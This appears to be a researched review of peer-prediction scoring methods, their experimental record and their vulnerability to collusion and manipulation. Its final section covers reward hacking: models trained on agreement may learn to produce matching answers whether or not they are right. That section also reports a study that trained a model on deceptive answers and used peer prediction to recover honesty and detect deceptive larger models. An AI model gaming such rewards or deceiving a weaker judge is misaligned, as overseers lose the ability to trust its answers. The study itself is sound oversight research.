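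The organizer also needs the right starting probabilities, and the buyers have to agree with them. Suppose the organizer thinks there is a 50% chance that a product is good, but a buyer familiar with the manufacturer puts it at 90%. If this buyer dislikes the product, they still think there is a 73% chance that the next buyer will like it. Saying "liked it" now has an expected score of −0.58, compared with −0.66 for telling the truth.

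Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the numbers their method needs from past ratings. A website can group products by the share of buyers who liked them, without finding out which products were really good. The organizer can also ask people for their starting beliefs before they see the product. But a forecaster may know something the organizer didn't ask about. In one of their examples, an economist on a grant panel can guess how the computer scientists will react to a proposal, and may shade the report so that it better predicts their ratings.

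### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, gets the missing numbers from the respondents. Each person gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people will choose each answer. The organizer then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If x is the share of respondents who gave an answer and y is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, everyone who gave that answer receives an information score of

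ln(x / y).

Suppose 40% of forecasters say a claim will replicate, but the average prediction is that only 25% will say so. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

People also receive a score for their predictions. For each possible answer, the organizer multiplies the actual share x by ln(p/x), where p is the share the person predicted, and adds up the results. The highest possible score is zero, for a perfect prediction. If everyone in the example predicted 25%, they would each lose 0.05. When both scores count equally, each person in the "yes" group gains 0.42 and each person in the "no" group loses 0.28. The gains and losses cancel out across the whole group, so the organizer can run this as a contest without adding any money.

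An honest person should expect their own answer to be surprisingly common, because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Lehmann describes a journal where 20% of submitted papers are good, and where reviewers like 40% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should expect 25% of the others to like it too, while one who dislikes it should expect only 14%. The reviewer who likes it therefore expects the others to underestimate its popularity.

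With many reviewers, the expected information scores in this example are:

| Reviewer's real opinion | Saying "publish" | Saying "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Reject | −0.24 | 0.01 |

The honest answer earns more in both rows. This result depends on several assumptions:

- The other respondents answer honestly.
- They all started with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.
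- People who hold the same opinion make the same predictions about everyone else.
- There are many respondents, and they choose from a fixed list of answers.
- They care only about their average payoff.

Later versions work with as few as two or three people, but the assumption about shared beliefs is harder to avoid. A forecaster who knows that their views are unusual can expect a higher score for lying, even if they are the only one who has noticed a real flaw. For example, they might think a claim will fail, expect 10% of people to say so, and expect the average prediction of that share to be 15%. Saying "no" would then earn ln(0.10/0.15) = −0.41, while saying "yes" would earn ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06.

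An organizer can partly test the assumptions by checking whether people who gave the same answer also made the same predictions. Lehmann found no study that reported this check, although public datasets show that respondents often start with very different beliefs. The scores can also look strange. In a survey on energy prices, experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% received high scores, but those who predicted 26–50% received a negative score. If the middle forecast was wrong, at least one of the other two should have been further off.

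### Asking psychologists about questionable practices

The best-known use of the truth serum is a survey about research misconduct, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012). Over 2,000 psychologists anonymously answered questions about ten questionable practices, such as reporting only the studies that worked. For each practice, they said whether they had done it, what percentage of their colleagues had, and how many of those colleagues would admit it.

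Some of the psychologists surveyed read that a scoring system would reward truthful answers, with a link to Prelec's paper. Because the survey was anonymous, the rewards were donations to charity. This group admitted to more than the control group did, but the differences were mostly small. In this group, 66.5% admitted leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper, compared with 63.4% of the control group. For presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, the shares were 35% and 27%, and for falsifying data, 1.7% and 0.6%. Admissions rose more for practices that respondents considered harder to defend.

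John and colleagues also combined respondents' admissions with their answers about colleagues to estimate how common each practice was. For some practices, the estimates approached 100%.

Lehmann objects that the truth serum works only if nothing but a psychologist's own conduct changes their estimate of how many colleagues did the same, but psychologists also hear gossip and read papers. Lehmann also notes that asking how many colleagues would admit a practice makes sense only if some will lie, while the truth serum makes honesty the best choice only if everyone else is honest. Lehmann adds that the psychologists were told only that truthful answers paid, so their reaction shows what happens when people believe such a promise, not that the formula works.

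Wording also matters. A later survey of German psychologists, which used different questions and a different definition of prevalence, put the share who left out measures below 10%. An Italian survey that followed the original more closely found 47.9%. The surveys differ by far more than the three percentage points that the truth-telling incentive added in the original.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

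In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues used the same two questions for a different purpose, to pick the correct answer after everyone has responded. Their method selects the answer whose actual popularity most exceeds its predicted popularity. In the earlier example, it would select "yes" even though most forecasters said "no", because the 40% who said "yes" exceeded the predicted 25%. As with the earlier question about Maine and Africa, the method relies on well-informed people expecting others to get the answer wrong. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts.

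An organizer can pay everyone the same amount and still select the surprisingly popular answer. Selecting answers this way and paying people by the formula can therefore succeed or fail separately. If the selected answer is often right, we learn that the answers contained useful information, but not that a payment made people more honest.

The evidence is mixed. Prelec and his colleagues found that their method was right more often than a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. Lehmann notes that these are weak benchmarks, and that the method did little or no better than simpler alternatives in several later studies. When researchers used it to predict American football games, counting only the answers of people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, it did slightly worse than media experts.

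A minority can also manipulate the selection by giving false predictions. Suppose 30 of 100 forecasters agree to say "yes" and predict that only 1% of people will say it. The other 70 honestly say "no" and predict that 35% will say "yes". The average prediction is about 25%, so "yes" becomes the surprisingly popular answer with 30% of the vote. The 30 forecasters would also come out ahead under the truth serum. They lose points for their false predictions but gain more from their inflated information scores, for a net gain of 0.13 each, while the honest forecasters lose 0.06 each.

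### Comparing answers across many questions

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) found a way to remove the reward for always giving the same answer. Their method requires people to answer several questions of the same kind, but not to predict anyone else's answers.

1. Pick a question that two people both answered. Add 1 point if they agree.

2. Pick two different questions, one that each of them answered. Subtract 1 point if those two answers happen to match.

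The subtraction measures how often the two would agree by chance. If "yes" and "no" are right equally often, the average payments are:

| How both people answer | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An irrelevant cue that is "yes" half of the time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

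The two judges agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Always saying "yes" no longer helps. But two people who say "yes" whenever a paper has an even number of pages score 0.50, almost three times as much as the honest judges, after reading only the last page number. Two judges who were always right would also score only 0.50.

Following the cue is also an equilibrium. If everyone else counts pages, an honest judge agrees with them only half the time and earns 0 on average. The page counters' answers contain no information about whether the claims are true, though they may look informative because they vary from question to question.

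Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward, but they assumed that each person has only a private impression of each question. The proof doesn't cover people who can all see the same irrelevant cue. Forecasters could, without conspiring, use a journal's prestige as the students in the earlier example used grammar.

When a question has more than two possible answers, counting only exact matches can be too strict. Suppose reviewers grade papers from 1 to 5, and when one gives a 4, another tends to give a 5. Correlated agreement, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. A 4 and a 5 could then count as a match, while a 1 and a 5 probably wouldn't. More complicated methods have stronger guarantees but need more questions; one of them needs about 20 if each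 question has ten possible answers.

None of these methods can distinguish a set of honest answers from the same answers reversed. If two judges who are right 80% of the time both reverse all their answers, they still agree 68% of the time and score 0.18.

Luck can also affect scores a lot, even when they are fair on average. In the example above, each honest judge scores an average of 0.18 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Someone guessing at random against an honest judge would average 0. The guesser would still do at least as well as an 80% judge about a third of the time over ten questions, and about 4% of the time over a hundred.

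Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested whether payments reflect the quality of people's work, using simulated students and real peer grades from four semesters. They point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. Most of the peer-prediction methods they tested did not measure the quality of grading noticeably better than simple baselines, and the ones that measured it best were easy to game. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some methods both more accurate at measuring quality and harder to game. Such a model has to describe the graders reasonably well, so the original problem of what the organizer must know partly returns.

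### What people did in experiments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled test of whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. Nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers played a Halloween game in which children visit one of two houses, chosen by a coin toss. M&M's make up 20% of the candies at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child gets one candy in secret and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child according to what the others claim.

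Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims from earlier rounds. Honesty was an equilibrium under all four payment rules.

| Payment rule | Main uninformative outcome | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and M&M's pay more | 46% of games: everyone says M&M's | about 5% |
| Matching pays the same for either candy | 36%: everyone says gummy bears | under 4% |
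| Unanimous answers are not an equilibrium | 11%: everyone answers at random | 0% |
| Unanimous answers pay very little | under 2%: everyone says M&M's | 0% |

Under the first rule, a player earned $1.50 a round if everyone said M&M's, and an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest. In the second game, players probably chose gummy bears because slightly more of them received that candy. The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on a single answer but didn't make them honest. Under the last rule, players would have earned $0.50 a round if everyone was honest and $0.15 if everyone gave the same answer, yet by the end about a quarter of them were always saying M&M's.

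A fifth set of players received $0.90 a round whatever they said, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when being honest takes no more effort than being strategic. These players played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so being in a group may explain some of the difference. But the other results show clearly that people may not choose an honest equilibrium even when one exists.

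Most tests of the truth serum have a different weakness. Researchers tell people that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain how, because Prelec thought the formula too complicated to explain. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and compares it to a fake lie detector. The method often works. In one study by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would give to charity said 77%, but others who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, which was told that a scoring system rewarded the truth, said 47%.

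People who are told that honest answers score best would probably react the same way if no scoring system existed. The promise may also be false, because it holds only if the system's assumptions are correct and everyone else is honest. Respondents who found that out might stop believing researchers.

Another experiment by Weaver and Prelec gives better evidence for the truth serum itself. They asked people which names and terms they recognized, some of which were invented. The researchers told participants nothing about honesty but showed them their score after every answer. As the survey went on, participants claimed to recognize fewer of the invented names.

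Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods, found the evidence that they work "sparse and weak", and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. A payment can't influence people who don't understand it, and the methods with the strongest mathematical guarantees tend to be the hardest to understand. Some studies paid a bonus only to the top third of scorers, which changes the incentive the researchers meant to test. In others, participants' forecasts were hardly better than guesses, so better incentives could not have revealed much knowledge.

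The review also rejects the popular shortcut of applying a peer-prediction formula to old forecasts and checking whether the accurate ones get high scores. Those forecasters expected to be paid for accuracy and might have answered differently if they had expected to be paid for resembling one another.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of peer prediction can fairly argue that the Halloween game made collusion unusually easy, because the same few people played together for many rounds and could see what the others had claimed. Miller and colleagues had recommended choosing the comparison partner at random after everyone has answered. They also suggested making each person's gain someone else's loss, so that a whole group can't profit by colluding. In their product example, buyers who all said "liked it" would then gain nothing, the same as honest buyers do on average.

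Pairing participants at random protects honest judges from small groups of colluders. In the multi-question example, two honest judges paired together score 0.18 each, two page counters score 0.50 each, and a mixed pair scores 0 each. Honest judges therefore score higher on average as long as fewer than about 26% of participants count pages. Above that share, page counters score higher, and honest judges have a reason to switch. One person who can open enough accounts could push the share past 26% alone.

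In simulations based on peer grades from large online courses, people gradually switch to whichever strategy earns the highest reward. The results suggest that newer methods make honesty more stable than older ones do.

Another reply is that honesty took no effort in the Halloween game, because players only had to name the candy they had received. Judging a research claim takes hours, and someone on fixed pay has little reason to spend them. In a 2025 experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, participants had to work out which of two boxes was the correct one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from it. One group bet on the correct box, and another bet on what other participants would answer, with the payments fully explained. The second group did fewer extra tasks than the first but significantly more than people on fixed pay, and the extra work made answers more accurate.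 This is some of the best evidence for peer prediction, although the marbles gave participants independent evidence and there was no easy cue they could all follow instead.

Burrell and Schoenebeck report that students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded quizzes more accurately when a peer-prediction method determined their extra credit than under simpler reward schemes. Lehmann describes the improvement as slight but significant.

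Some researchers have designed simpler methods in response to the criticism about complexity. One is choice-matching, in which each person answers one question that nobody can check and another that someone eventually can. In Lehmann's illustration, the first asks how much of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and the second asks whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Part of each person's pay depends on their own accuracy on the second question, and the rest depends on the accuracy, on that same question, of everyone who gave the same answer to the first. A skeptic who expects other skeptics to be right about 2030 therefore has a reason to give the same answer as them about 2100.

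This ties the payment to a real outcome, so a group can't earn a high score just by agreeing. But it works only if people believe the two answers are correlated, and pairs of questions like that are hard to find. Researchers in Warsaw asked residents what they would pay for new solar panels, and paired this with a question about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought that someone who would pay more for the panels would also give more for trees, and 25% thought the opposite.

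## Can an accuracy score be reconstructed from the forecasts alone?

Most peer-prediction payments reward some kind of agreement, so a high payment doesn't show how close someone's forecasts were to the truth. Surrogate scoring rules try to estimate the score each forecaster would have earned if the organizer had known the right answers. Liu and Chen proposed them in 2018, and *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022) extended the theory and tested it on more data. The organizer first needs a way to correct a score for the errors in a proxy for the right answer, and then a way to estimate those errors from the forecasts.

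### Correcting for known errors

Suppose a proxy misses 30% of true claims and wrongly passes 10% of false ones. With the same symbols as before, e₁ = 0.30 and e₀ = 0.10. Let S(p, true) and S(p, false) be the scores that a forecast of p would earn against the truth. If the proxy shows "true", the forecaster receives

[(1 − e₀) × S(p, true) − e₁ × S(p, false)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀),

and if it shows "false", the forecaster receives

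[(1 − e₁) × S(p, false) − e₀ × S(p, true)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

Here is the calculation for a forecast of 0.8, using the score 1 − (p − outcome)²:

1. Against the truth, the forecast would earn 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if it is false.

2. If the proxy shows "true", the corrected score is (0.9 × 0.96 − 0.3 × 0.36) / 0.6 = 1.26.

3. If the proxy shows "false", the corrected score is (0.7 × 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.96) / 0.6 = 0.26.

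4. A true claim gets a "true" from the proxy 70% of the time, so the average score is 0.7 × 1.26 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.96. A false claim gets one 10% of the time, so the average is 0.1 × 1.26 + 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.36.

Both averages equal the scores against the truth, which restores the incentive to be honest. Without the correction, a forecaster who thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true would do best to report 58%, the chance that the proxy shows "true". With the correction, the forecaster's average score is 0.84 for reporting 80% and 0.79 for reporting 58%.

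A corrected score can exceed the perfect score of 1, as the 1.26 does, to make up for the occasions when the proxy wrongly shows "false". The correction also makes scores noisier. If claims given an 80% forecast turn out true 80% of the time, their corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.24 for scores against the truth. The organizer therefore needs about four times as many claims for an equally reliable average.

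Worse proxies add more noise. If the proxy were wrong 45% of the time for both true and false claims, the gap between the two corrected scores would grow from 1 point to 6. If e₁ and e₀ add up to 1, the proxy shows "true" equally often for true and false claims, so it provides no information about which claims are true.

### Estimating the errors from agreement

An organizer who has only forecasts can score each forecaster against the others. For each claim, the organizer picks another forecaster at random and turns that person's probability into a yes/no answer by lottery, so that a forecast of 70% becomes "yes" 70% of the time. The organizer then needs the error rates of these answers.

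Agreement between forecasters can reveal them. Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and the answers have the same error rates as the proxy above. They then say "true" for 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If forecasters make their mistakes independently, the organizer will see the following:

| Answers compared | Calculation | Share of claims on which all say "true" |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 | c₁ = 46% |
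| Two | 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.1² | c₂ = 29.8% |
| Three | 0.6 × 0.7³ + 0.4 × 0.1³ | c₃ = 20.62% |

The organizer knows only the last column and has three unknowns: the share of claims that are true, the share a of true claims that get a "true", and the share b of false claims that get one. Three equations are enough to find them. They imply that

a + b = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.80

and

a × b = (c₁c₃ − c₂²) / (c₂ − c₁²) = 0.07.

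The only two numbers that add up to 0.80 and multiply to 0.07 are 0.7 and 0.1, so the organizer has recovered both without knowing any of the answers.

The organizer can't tell from the equations which number belongs to the true claims. Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and forecasters say "true" for 70% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The forecasts would look the same if 40% of the claims were true and forecasters said "true" for 10% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. To choose between these cases, the organizer needs to know from an outside source whether more than half of the claims are true. An organizer who gets this wrong will reverse all the scores, so a forecast of 0.8 would average a score of 0.36 on true claims and 0.96 on false ones.

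That bit, whether more or less than half of the answers are "yes", is hard to get for replications, because SCORE's success rate was just under or just over half, depending on the weighting. Liu and Chen suggest adding some questions with known answers, which can move the share of "yes" answers away from 50%.

### What the method assumes

The method depends on four conditions:

- Independent errors. Once we know whether a claim is true, one forecaster's mistake must tell us nothing about another's.
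- Many similar questions. The error rates must be the same for every question, and the organizer needs enough questions to estimate them.
- One bit of outside information, as described above.
- The same strategy on every question. Forecasters may lie, but each has to turn beliefs into reports in the same way throughout.

In the example, an organizer with 300 claims and three forecasts on each would typically misjudge each error rate by about 4 percentage points. If the proxy missed 30% of true claims but the organizer estimated 34%, a forecaster who believed 80% would expect the best score from reporting 86%. Questions with more possible answers need much more data, because going from two possible answers to three raises the number of unknowns from three to eight.

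When all four conditions hold and there are enough questions and forecasters, a forecaster earns the highest average score by being honest, whatever the others do, as long as their answers contain some information. Economists call this a dominant strategy. It is a stronger guarantee than the equilibria in the previous section, where honesty is the best strategy only if others are honest too. If everyone else reversed their answers, the organizer could detect this from the outside information and correct for it. If everyone always said "true", the organizer would see that the answers were uninformative and pay nothing.

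But Liu and Chen prove that no scoring method can guarantee that honesty earns more than lying if people may change their strategy from question to question. Suppose one forecaster has evidence for a claim and another has evidence against it. Since the rest of the group can use any strategy on any question, their answers might look the same in both cases. To reward honesty, the organizer would have to pay the first forecaster more for saying "true" and the second more for saying "false". But the organizer sees only the answers and must pay the same amount for the same answer in both cases, so at least one of the two has no reason to be honest. A fixed payment would remove any gain from lying, but it would give nobody a reason to prefer the truth.

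Liu and Chen argue that it is a mild assumption that each person uses the same strategy for every question when they answer only a few. That seems optimistic for research claims, because someone who judges two papers can still be honest about one and repeat the popular view of the other.

### Tests on human forecasts

Liu and Chen first tried the method on seven sets of answers to questions whose right answers they knew. The table gives four examples, with separate error rates for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no".

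| Subject | Real error rates | Estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 45% and 22% | 45% and 22% |
| General knowledge | 49% and 45% | 35% and 31% |
| Skin lesions | 29% and 43% | 13% and 29% |
| Art prices | 26% and 67% | 23% and 59% |

The method worked perfectly for this group's answers about capitals. It also detected that people were usually wrong about one kind of art question. But it badly underestimated the error rates for general knowledge and skin lesions. Across all seven datasets, 11 of the 14 estimated error rates were too low and none was too high. We should expect this if people shared some of their mistakes, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

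Liu and colleagues later compared each person's surrogate score with the score based on real outcomes in 14 datasets, seven of them from forecasting tournaments. The correlation was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14, whichever of three scoring rules they used. However, the surrogate scores again made people look too accurate, with penalties about 20% too low. Multiplying every penalty by 1.25 would roughly fix the average without changing anyone's rank.

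These datasets may have been an easier test than replication forecasting. In the seven tournament datasets, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, so agreeing with the crowd was nearly the same as being accurate. Liu and colleagues also mainly used each person's last forecast before a question closed, when the news may already have made the answer fairly clear. With first forecasts, the surrogate penalty rose by 0.69 points for each point of the real penalty, compared with 0.74 for last forecasts.

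The results were weaker when each question had only four or five forecasts. Surrogate scores correlated above 0.5 with the real scores in more than half of the datasets. But a simpler method, which scores each forecast against a more extreme version of the crowd's average, reached correlations above 0.8 more often than surrogate scores did under two of the three scoring rules. None of these forecasters had expected to be paid by surrogate scores, so the tests don't show how people would behave if they were.

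Surrogate scores can also help an organizer combine forecasts. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, gave each forecaster a peer score and kept only the best-scoring tenth on each question, or the top ten if that was more. They then averaged those forecasts, either directly or with a formula that makes the result more extreme. If every forecast is 70%, the formula gives about 84%. Across the 14 datasets, this produced more accurate forecasts than four existing methods that also had no access to past results.

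Wang and colleagues tried five kinds of peer score, including surrogate scores, and found no significant difference in the improvement they produced. One explanation is that all five filter out careless forecasters, whose answers differ from everyone else's at random. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean that the scores can identify an expert who sees what the crowd has missed.

### SCORE's monthly prizes

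The Replication Markets team also used surrogate scores to decide its monthly survey prizes. In their 2020 paper about the project, Liu and colleagues say that the team scored each of a round's 30 batches separately and gave prizes to the top performers in each.

Ten claims are very few for choosing a winner. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of the ten claims an 80% chance of replicating, and another gives each 50%. Even when scored against real results, the better forecaster would lose about 12% of the time. With corrected scores based on the proxy in the earlier example, that rises to about 20%. Luck would matter even more in a contest among hundreds of people.

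Someone competing for a prize might also try to guess what the crowd would say instead of whether the study would replicate. One of the organizers conceded that this was possible in principle, but said participants were really predicting the best estimate the team could extract from independent surveys. The organizer added that beating the method would take a lot of coordination and that predicting the truth was probably a good strategy.

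Whether this reply works depends on what a forecaster knows about the others. Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true. If you know only the crowd's usual error rates, you should expect a randomly chosen forecaster to say "true" 22% of the time, and an honest forecast gives you the highest expected score. But if you have found a flaw that you think most people will miss, you might expect 80% of them to say "true". Your honest forecast of 20% would then score 0.26 on average, while a forecast of 100% would score 1.17, so you would do better by hiding what you found.

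In the eighth round, the team discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. According to the organizer, the attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, but did less damage than the team had feared.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues combined the survey answers, giving more weight to people with high surrogate scores, and compared the results with market prices. They report a strong correlation, which they consider a positive sign if both surveys and markets reflect real accuracy. They acknowledge that they can't claim much about whether they found the best experts.

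The check is weak because the surveys and markets drew on the same pool of participants, who saw the same summaries and statistics for each claim. If participants in both followed the original p-value, which also set the starting market prices, the surveys and markets would agree closely even about claims for which the p-value was misleading.

The organizers also couldn't use later replications to check whether the right people had won the prizes. There were only 37 high-powered replications, so at least seven out of eight batches had none. The organizers could still check the combined forecasts against the results of those 37.

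### Predicting a better-informed group

An organizer can choose a reference group that makes fewer mistakes than the crowd, instead of correcting for the crowd's mistakes. Karger and colleagues proposed a method called reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organizer randomly divides forecasters into groups, and people in one group earn more when their group's median forecast is closer to another group's median. One person has little influence on either median, so colluding is harder than when two people only have to match each other.

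Lehmann describes the main test, in which 1,284 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, completed ten forecasting tasks. One group received fixed pay, another earned more for accuracy, and a third had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The third group was significantly more accurate than the group on fixed pay and slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than the group paid for accuracy. The third group and the group paid for accuracy spent about the same amount of time and consulted about the same number of sources.

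This is encouraging, but the experiment departed from the proposed method, in which people predict a group much like their own. Here they predicted superforecasters, and anyone who assumes that these experts are nearly always right will try to find the right answer. Lehmann therefore regards the experiment as closer to scoring people against a good proxy. In another study he reviews, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) asked about unlikely events and scored people against a combined forecast. This improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

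It remains unclear how experts would behave when predicting other experts. A specialist with unpublished data may leave it out of their forecast because they expect the reference group's median not to reflect it. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but both teams had read the same public evidence, and nobody could check whether either was right.

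### Markets that settle themselves

A market can create a better-informed reference by letting later traders learn from earlier ones. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that works without ever using the real outcome.

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability.

2. After every report, the market ends with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.

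3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Most traders earn points according to how much their report improved on the previous one, judged against that last forecast.

4. The last few traders receive a fixed fee.

In the earlier market example, a trader who moved the forecast from 50% to 60% gained 26.3 points if the study replicated and lost 32.2 if it failed. In a self-resolving market with the same settings, if the last forecast were 70%, the trader would earn 70% of the gain minus 30% of the loss, or about 8.8 points. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, nobody earns points.

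The fixed fee is there because a trader can influence the people who come next. Someone who reports 90% without believing it might persuade the next trader to report 80%. If that trader were last, the lie would be profitable. But if many people with their own information trade between the liar and the last trader, their knowledge should outweigh the lie, and the last forecast should be close to what an honest trader would expect.

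Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational, start with the same beliefs, care only about their average payoff and make their mistakes independently. Ordinary prediction markets need very similar assumptions to guarantee honesty, but they also settle on a real outcome, so a crowd that is wrong is penalized.

A self-resolving market needs many traders. Suppose it has a 5% chance of ending after each report and pays the last ten traders the fixed fee. It would have 20 traders on average, and a trader would have only a 60% chance of being paid for accuracy. If the chance of ending were 1%, a trader's chance of being paid for accuracy would rise to 90%, but the market would need 100 traders on average. In SCORE's first round, each claim attracted fewer than six trades.

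An organizer could also run an ordinary market, stop it at a random time and settle it at the closing price, as Ahlstrom-Vij proposed in 2020. Lehmann compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a contract is worth. Traders who expect a high price can produce one by buying.

Something similar may already have happened in a replication market, though not by design. Lehmann reports that the Many Labs 2 replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, and that none of the participating psychologists objected. *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell, 2019) describes the market, but the account of the payments comes from Lehmann's review.

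If that account is right, the decision favored optimists. Someone with one "yes" contract on each of the 24 studies would have received about 15 points at the market's average price, instead of the 11 they would have received from the real results. As Lehmann notes, this episode is not evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders thought they were betting on replications. If they had known that only the final price mattered, they would have had a reason to predict or influence that price.

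### Making the reference agree

Shared mistakes are the easiest way to raise a surrogate score. Suppose every forecaster follows the same p-value rule, answering "true" for 60% of claims and, as in the earlier market data, getting about 73% of all claims right. Because their answers are identical, any two or three forecasters all say "true" as often as one does, 60% of the time. The equations then give a = 1 and b = 0, so the organizer concludes that the forecasters never make mistakes and gives each an average score of 1. A newcomer who knew the truth about every claim would agree with them only about 73% of the time and score about 0.73.

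As in the example with page numbers, the forecasters don't have to conspire. Adding more forecasters won't help if they all use the same rule. Checking how often four forecasters agree won't help either. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the first three percentages determine that figure, so the organizer would know something was wrong if the real figure differed. But when everyone follows one rule, four forecasters also say "true" 60% of the time, as the equations predict.

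Forecasters can also adjust their reports to the type of question. Suppose the other forecasters judge 10% of true claims about surveys and 50% of true claims about brain scans to be false, but the organizer uses the average of 30% for both. They also judge 10% of false claims of either type to be true. A forecaster who is 80% sure of a claim would then do best to report 100% if it is about surveys and 53% if it is about brain scans. The organizer could estimate error rates separately for each type, but this leaves fewer claims for each estimate, and forecasters may notice differences that the organizer has not.

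In a self-resolving market, a trader can manipulate the last forecast. They could move the forecast from 50% to 60% early on, then later use a second account to report 99%. If the market ended there, the first account would earn 25.7 points, whereas it would have lost 2.9 if the last forecast had been 50%. The second account risks nothing if it is last, because it receives the fixed fee. Honest traders can correct the forecast if the market continues, but a person with many accounts can keep trying. The proof doesn't cover this manipulation because it assumes that each person trades only once.

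An organizer who suspects shared mistakes can compare the estimated error rates with the results of a few real replications. This would reveal the mistakes of the p-value crowd, whose estimated error rates are zero, but would be less useful for detecting smaller problems. With 37 replications, about half of them successful, and one forecast for each, an error rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Collecting more forecasts on the same 37 claims would narrow the margin only to the extent that the forecasters made different mistakes.

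## What happens when AI models are scored by their agreement?

A developer can ask a language model the same question dozens of times and see within minutes how often the answers match. This costs little, needs no replication, and doesn't require a judge who knows more than the model. People paid by peer prediction have to understand the payments or at least trust them, but a model trained with agreement as its reward doesn't need to understand the formula, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Training will therefore also reinforce any way of producing matching answers that doesn't depend on their being right.

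### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, scores them.

1. The expert reads the question and calculates how probable participant t's answer, Aₜ, is.

2. The expert reads participant s's answer, Aₛ, and calculates the probability of Aₜ again.

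3. Participant s earns log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ), which is positive if reading Aₛ made Aₜ easier to predict.

4. A program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up the results.

Suppose the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that another participant will say "yes", and that participant does. An answer that raises the expert's estimate to 80% scores ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47. A misleading answer that lowers it to 20% scores −0.92, and a vague one that leaves it at 50% scores 0.

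Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

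In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues checked whether scores could be used to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. They compare the expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and must rely on testimony. Because of that reliance, misleading testimony does more damage to the juror's predictions and so earns a lower score.

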